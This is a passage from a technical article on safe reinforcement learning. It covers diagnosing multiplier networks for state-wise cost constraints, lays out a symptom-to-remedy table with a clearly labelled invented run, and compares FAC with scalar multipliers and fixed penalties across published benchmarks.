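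The network also responds slowly. If it can move a penalty by 0.025 per cycle, raising the penalty for a new hazard to 1 takes 40 cycles, or 8,000 gradient steps. The quadratic term partly compensates for this delay.

Fitting the target more closely would make the network respond faster but also make it more sensitive to errors in the cost critic. In the earlier example of a safe state where the critic predicts a cost of 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the target rises by 0.5 in every cycle at ρ = 5. With an exact fit, this small error would produce a penalty of 50 after 100 cycles. ALaM's five small steps limit this growth, though that may not be their purpose.

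One solution is to use a smaller weight in the target than in the policy's loss. With a weight of 0.5 in the target and 5 in the loss, the false penalty grows ten times more slowly, while the policy keeps its full damping. In the one-parameter example, the multiplier's error shrinks by about 8% per exact round instead of 83%. There seem to be no published experiments with this approach.

Switching an existing multiplier network from ascent to regression takes a few lines of code. A sensible first version would freeze a copy of the network, clip the target at the cap, and start with ALaM's interval and learning rate. The number of regression steps can then go up until each fit closes a noticeable part of the gap to the target at typical states near a hazard. A tenth of the gap is a guess, and the fraction should be lower if the cost critic is still unreliable.

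## Checking a run and deciding whether the network is worth it

Most papers plot return and average cost, but these curves do not show why a multiplier network is failing. A run can keep its average cost within the limit while the network loses the penalty it had learned for one hazard and over-penalises the safe states around another.

### What to log

**The median and 99th percentile of λ** help show whether a rise in the mean is spread across all states or concentrated in a few. If the mean rises from 1 to 2, λ may have risen by 1 in every state or by 100 in 1% of them. The median rises only in the first case. In a batch of 256, only two or three states lie above the 99th percentile, so a sample of about 10,000 states from the replay buffer gives a much steadier estimate of it.

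With a suitable cap, the **share of states at the cap** should level off near the share of infeasible states. If it keeps growing, either the cap is too low or high penalties are spreading to states that don't need them.

**Fixed probe states.** The program should track λ and the violation on a few hundred saved states, because the replay buffer changes during training and its percentiles can move even when the network does not. These states should cover open space, safe states near hazards, feasible states at a hazard's edge and states where harm is unavoidable. They should also include hazards that the agent met early and no longer visits, because forgetting shows up there. The program should save the raw observations and standardise them again at each check, since the averages used for standardising may have changed.

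**Predicted against observed cost.** If the simulator can be restarted from the probe states, the practitioner runs the current policy from them for about 500 steps, adds up the discounted cost and compares it with the prediction. At γ = 0.99, later steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. Rare harm takes many restarts to measure accurately. If a crash costs 1 and happens in 10% of episodes, 20 restarts give a standard error of 0.07, and 400 give 0.015.

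This check can determine whether a method works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that bias in the cost critic was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and that established corrections did not help. Updating the scalar multiplier from the real cost of each training episode helped, provided the learning rate was low enough.

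**The lag between cost peaks and multiplier peaks.** Under dual ascent, the multiplier should peak when the predicted violation crosses zero. Recording when the observed cost falls below the limit, when the predicted cost does, and when λ peaks shows where the delay comes from. If these happen at steps 400,000, 415,000 and 416,000, the critic accounts for 15,000 of the 16,000 steps of delay, and lowering the optimiser's momentum would hardly help. The lag is best measured on the probe states at the edge of a hazard, because averaging over all states blurs the peaks.

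### From symptom to remedy

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table gives a test for each before the remedy. The tests follow from the mechanisms in the earlier sections, but no published study seems to have validated them as a set.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it from its rivals | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of λ climbs, median stays flat | Infeasible states | Start a policy trained only to minimise cost in those states. If it meets the limit, they are feasible | Cap λ |
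| λ rises at safe probe states with predicted slack | Spill-over | Train a copy of the network without the dangerous states and see whether λ falls | Standardise inputs, then cap λ |
| λ rises at safe probe states with a predicted violation | Overestimating critic | Restart there. The observed cost is below the limit | Correct the critic or raise a very small threshold |
| λ falls at old hazards | Forgetting | Restart there. The observed cost is still above the limit | Add a quadratic penalty |
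| Observed cost exceeds the limit while λ falls | Underestimating critic | Predicted cost at the same states is below the limit | Use two cost critics, then a margin |
| Cost and λ swing in turn | Multiplier too fast | Freeze the multiplier network. The swings die out | Lower its learning rate, then add damping |
| Feasible states sit at the cap and still violate | Cap too low | Double the cap in a second run. Violations fall | Raise the cap |
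| Violations near hazards despite a high λ | Policy too random | Run the policy's average action. Violations mostly disappear | Lower the randomness target |
| Low return and cost, λ falling slowly from the start | Starting penalty too high | Restart training with a lower output bias. Return recovers | Keep the lower bias |

If the penalty falls at an old hazard, the multiplier network may have forgotten the hazard, or the policy may have learned to handle it, in which case the lower penalty is correct. The critic's prediction there may be as outdated as the penalty, so the only way to tell is to restart the policy at the hazard and check whether it still violates the constraint.

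### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A simulated car has a limit of 0.1 on its discounted cost, and the multiplier network has no cap. Between 1 million and 2 million steps, the mean penalty over the replay buffer rises from about 1 to about 3, and the return falls. Infeasible states, spill-over and an overestimating critic could each explain the rise.

| Probe group | Share of buffer | λ at 1 million | λ at 2 million | Predicted cost at 2 million | Observed cost at 2 million |
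|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 70% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Safe, near an obstacle | 20% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Feasible, at a hazard's edge | 8% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Crash unavoidable | 2% | 20 | 75 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The median stays at 0.1 while the 99th percentile rises from 20 to 75, which suggests that only infeasible states are involved. A policy trained only to minimise cost still incurs a cost of 2.6 in the last group, which supports the label "unavoidable". These states account for 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 of the rise in the mean, a little over half.

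Another 0.8 comes from safe states near obstacles, which don't show up in the percentiles at all. This part probably explains the lower return, because the car now avoids gaps it could pass through safely. The critic isn't the cause, since it predicts a cost of 0.04 in these states, close to the observed 0.03. Both are below the limit, so these states' own updates lower the penalty, and updates from other states must be raising it.

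To confirm this, the practitioner makes two copies of the multiplier network, freezes the policy and critic, and trains each copy for 500 updates. The penalty near obstacles starts at 5.0 and rises to 5.4 in the copy trained on ordinary batches, but falls to 4.9 in the copy trained on batches without the crash states. The practitioner therefore diagnoses spill-over from infeasible states.

A cap of 10 that depends on the sign of the violation would address both problems, since the crash states would no longer drive the multipliers up. Recovery would be slow, however, because a multiplier that falls by 0.1 every 500 updates takes 20,000 updates to go from 5 back to 1. Reloading the multiplier network saved at 1 million steps, with the cap in place, is quicker.

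The same rise in the mean would need a different remedy if the critic overestimated costs. If it predicted a cost of 0.30 near obstacles and the observed cost were 0.03, the overestimate would directly raise the penalties in those states, and the second copy would keep rising even without the crash states. A cap would only limit the damage until someone corrected the critic.

### FAC's results from 2021

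Diagnostics can make a multiplier network work better, but a scalar multiplier might have been enough, with less effort. The original case for the network rests largely on two navigation tasks in which Ma and colleagues allowed dangerous actions on up to 10% of steps and called a test episode dangerous if it exceeded that rate. They compared the network with scalar multipliers on TRPO and PPO, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the constraint into each policy step.

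| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | TRPO, scalar | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO, scalar | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car Goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | TRPO, scalar | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO, scalar | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

The comparison doesn't show that the network caused the very large difference in dangerous episodes. The baselines had to meet the limit only on average. A policy that averages exactly 10% will exceed 10% in about half its episodes if the rates are spread evenly around the average, so the baselines' constraint permits a count of about 50. FAC had a stricter constraint and averaged only about 6%. A scalar multiplier with its limit tightened to 6% might also have had few dangerous episodes, perhaps at a similar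 loss of return.

The base algorithms differed too. FAC used soft actor-critic with a replay buffer, while the baselines learned from fresh data. This may also explain why FAC had the highest average return in three running tasks with a speed limit, despite its stricter constraint.

### Comparisons with closer baselines

SafeRL-Kit builds the methods on the same actor-critic algorithm, TD3, with the same network sizes and a cost threshold of 0.1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested them on two tasks, driving a race car under a speed limit and driving a car through dense traffic in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The fixed penalty in the table has a weight of 5 and applies only in states where a violation is predicted. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

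| Task and measure | Scalar multiplier | FAC | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, reward | 566 ± 69 | 632 ± 35 | 685 ± 3 |
| Speed limit, cost per episode | 7.3 ± 3.1 | 7.8 ± 5.2 | 5.4 ± 0.5 |
| MetaDrive, success rate | 74% ± 5 | 68% ± 4 | 73% ± 5 |
| MetaDrive, cost per episode | 9.2 ± 4.9 | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |

In traffic, FAC had about a third of the scalar multiplier's cost and a slightly lower success rate. This is better evidence for state-wise penalties than the 2021 results. With the speed limit, FAC and the scalar had similar costs. FAC updated its multiplier only every 12 steps, while the scalar had no such delay, which could affect the comparison. The fixed penalty, which has no learned multiplier, did about as well as FAC in traffic and better with the speed limit. Much of FAC's advantage over the scalar in traffic may therefore come from penalising each state's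 violation separately, which does not require a network.

FAC was also harder to tune. Raising the multiplier's learning rate hurt FAC more than it hurt the scalar multiplier, a result repeated in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022).

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares TRPO with a scalar multiplier to TRPO with a multiplier network. Both methods used the same network sizes and policy settings, but the multiplier learning rate was tuned separately for each. Averaged over robots, the network earned more reward in every type of task but had slightly higher costs, except in Defense, where the robot prevents moving targets from entering a protected area. In the Goal tasks, the extra cost was clearest for a swimming robot and a four-legged one. The pattern was reversed in traffic, where the network was safer and slightly less successful.

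GUARD's formula may explain the reversal. It multiplies λ(s) by the violation of the average constraint, which is the same number for every state. If the code does the same, the network gets no direct information about which states are dangerous. The cost target was also zero, so nothing pushed either multiplier down.

Seo compared FAC, PPO with a scalar multiplier, and PPO with a multiplier network trained on observed cost. On Car Goal, all three reached similar returns. FAC's cost fluctuated strongly throughout, while both PPO versions reduced their cost steadily. Comparing the two PPO versions is a better test of the network, which showed no clear advantage over the scalar multiplier on this task.

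The network did look steadier on Car Button. It met its constraint from about epoch 100, while the scalar version was unstable between epochs 300 and 600 and then recovered. But Seo had relaxed the limit to 0.3 per step for this task. A step inside a single hazard has a cost of at most 0.2, so only a collision, a wrong button or overlapping hazards could raise the penalty.

FAC may also have trained for far fewer steps than the PPO versions. Seo's separate tuning experiments used 2,000 steps per epoch for FAC and 30,000 for PPO with a network. If the comparison kept those settings, 1,000 epochs gave FAC 2 million steps and PPO 30 million. FAC's return on Car Button began to improve around epoch 800, which would be 1.6 million steps. PPO would have taken that many steps by epoch 54.

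Zhang and colleagues also compared a scalar with a plain network on a common base in their tests of ALaM, and both oscillated strongly.

### Isolating the effect of the network

A clean comparison would keep the base algorithm, critics, cost signal, threshold, replay buffer and multiplier update interval the same, and include five versions:

- a multiplier network with the state as input
- the same network with a constant input, which makes it a scalar multiplier with the same architecture and optimiser
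- an ordinary scalar multiplier
- a scalar multiplier with its limit tightened until its average cost matches the network's
- a fixed penalty on each state's positive violation

Comparing the network with the constant-input version shows the effect of letting the penalty depend on the state. The tightened scalar tests whether the network does more than make the policy cautious overall, and the fixed penalty tests whether the weight needs to be learned. Each version needs its own learning-rate search, because the same rate does not make them all learn at the same speed. Besides return and average cost, the results should include the share of feasible starting states from which the policy exceeds the limit, since the network is meant to reduce that share. With ten seeds for each of the five versions, the final comparison takes 50 runs. None of the papers above includes all five versions.

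### When a scalar is enough

A scalar multiplier fits best when the real requirement is an average, such as total energy use or wear on a machine. State-wise constraints would then forbid acceptable behaviour.

A single weight λ can also work when the requirement applies to every state, because its effect varies between states. The policy responds to λ multiplied by the gradient of the predicted cost. In open space, no reasonable action changes the predicted cost much, so the gradient is near zero and even a large λ has little influence. The weight matters mainly near hazards, and if the right penalty is similar across those states, one value can work for all of them.

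This may be why *EigenSafe* (2025) could use a scalar multiplier, even though in its theory the multiplier varies with state and action. This flexibility turned out not to be critical, and the scalar grew large enough to enforce the constraints.

After training a run with a scalar multiplier, a practitioner can roughly check whether a network is worth it by computing the ratio of reward gradient to cost gradient at states near the threshold, the same ratio used earlier to choose a cap. If the 90th percentile of this ratio is less than about twice the 10th (the factor of two is a guess), a network will help little. If it is ten times the 10th, any single multiplier will be badly wrong at some states.

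A scalar multiplier is also the safer choice when there is little data near hazards, or when the critic's error in safe states is larger than the threshold, because it averages out some of the errors.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty removes the oscillation between multiplier and policy because the multiplier never changes. It suits a task whose reward, cost and limit will stay the same, and for which a sweep over several penalty values is practical. SafeRL-Kit's version is the natural choice for state-wise constraints.

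*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reproducible rule for choosing the value. It tests eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and finds the upper bound, which is the largest value before the return stops staying above 75% of the unpenalised return. It then excludes any value up to that bound whose return is clearly below the unpenalised return, and picks the remaining value with the fewest violations. The upper bound ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. The rule protects return but does not check a cost limit, so when the limit is binding, the smallest value that meets it is a better choice. The paper ran its sweep on models that were already trained. In ordinary training each value needs its own runs, so testing eight values with three seeds takes 24 runs.

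A fixed multiplier can exceed the cost limit even when it is chosen by a careful sweep. Spoor and colleagues chose the best of 25 fixed multiplier values for each of four navigation tasks. At a cost limit of 10, the chosen values gave an average cost of 11.4 on one task and 11.9 on another, while dual ascent met the limit on all four. At a limit of 25, dual ascent went slightly over on three. No method was consistently best across their eight tasks, and the sweep alone took 25 × 10 × 8 = 2,000 runs.

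Learned multipliers can also work clearly better than fixed ones. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), they led to fewer and smaller constraint violations than either small or large fixed values.

### Deciding in practice

A scalar multiplier is the sensible starting point because it is quick to set up and its failures show whether a network could help. Once the policy trained with it meets the limit on average, the practitioner measures the cost from several hundred feasible starting states. If few exceed the limit, a network is unnecessary. If many do, the next things to try are a tighter limit and a fixed penalty on each state's violation.

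The network is worth its extra tuning if both of these lose too much return and the required penalty varies widely between states. It also needs enough data from hazards and a cost critic that is accurate near them.

Another reason to train a network is to use λ(s) as a warning signal after training. In two test scenarios on Point Goal, Seo's network output low values away from obstacles and higher values as the robot approached them. A cost critic gives a similar warning without a multiplier network, so this use justifies training one mainly when the system must also recognise infeasible states. Anyone relying on the network for that should first check that it recognises them among the probe states.
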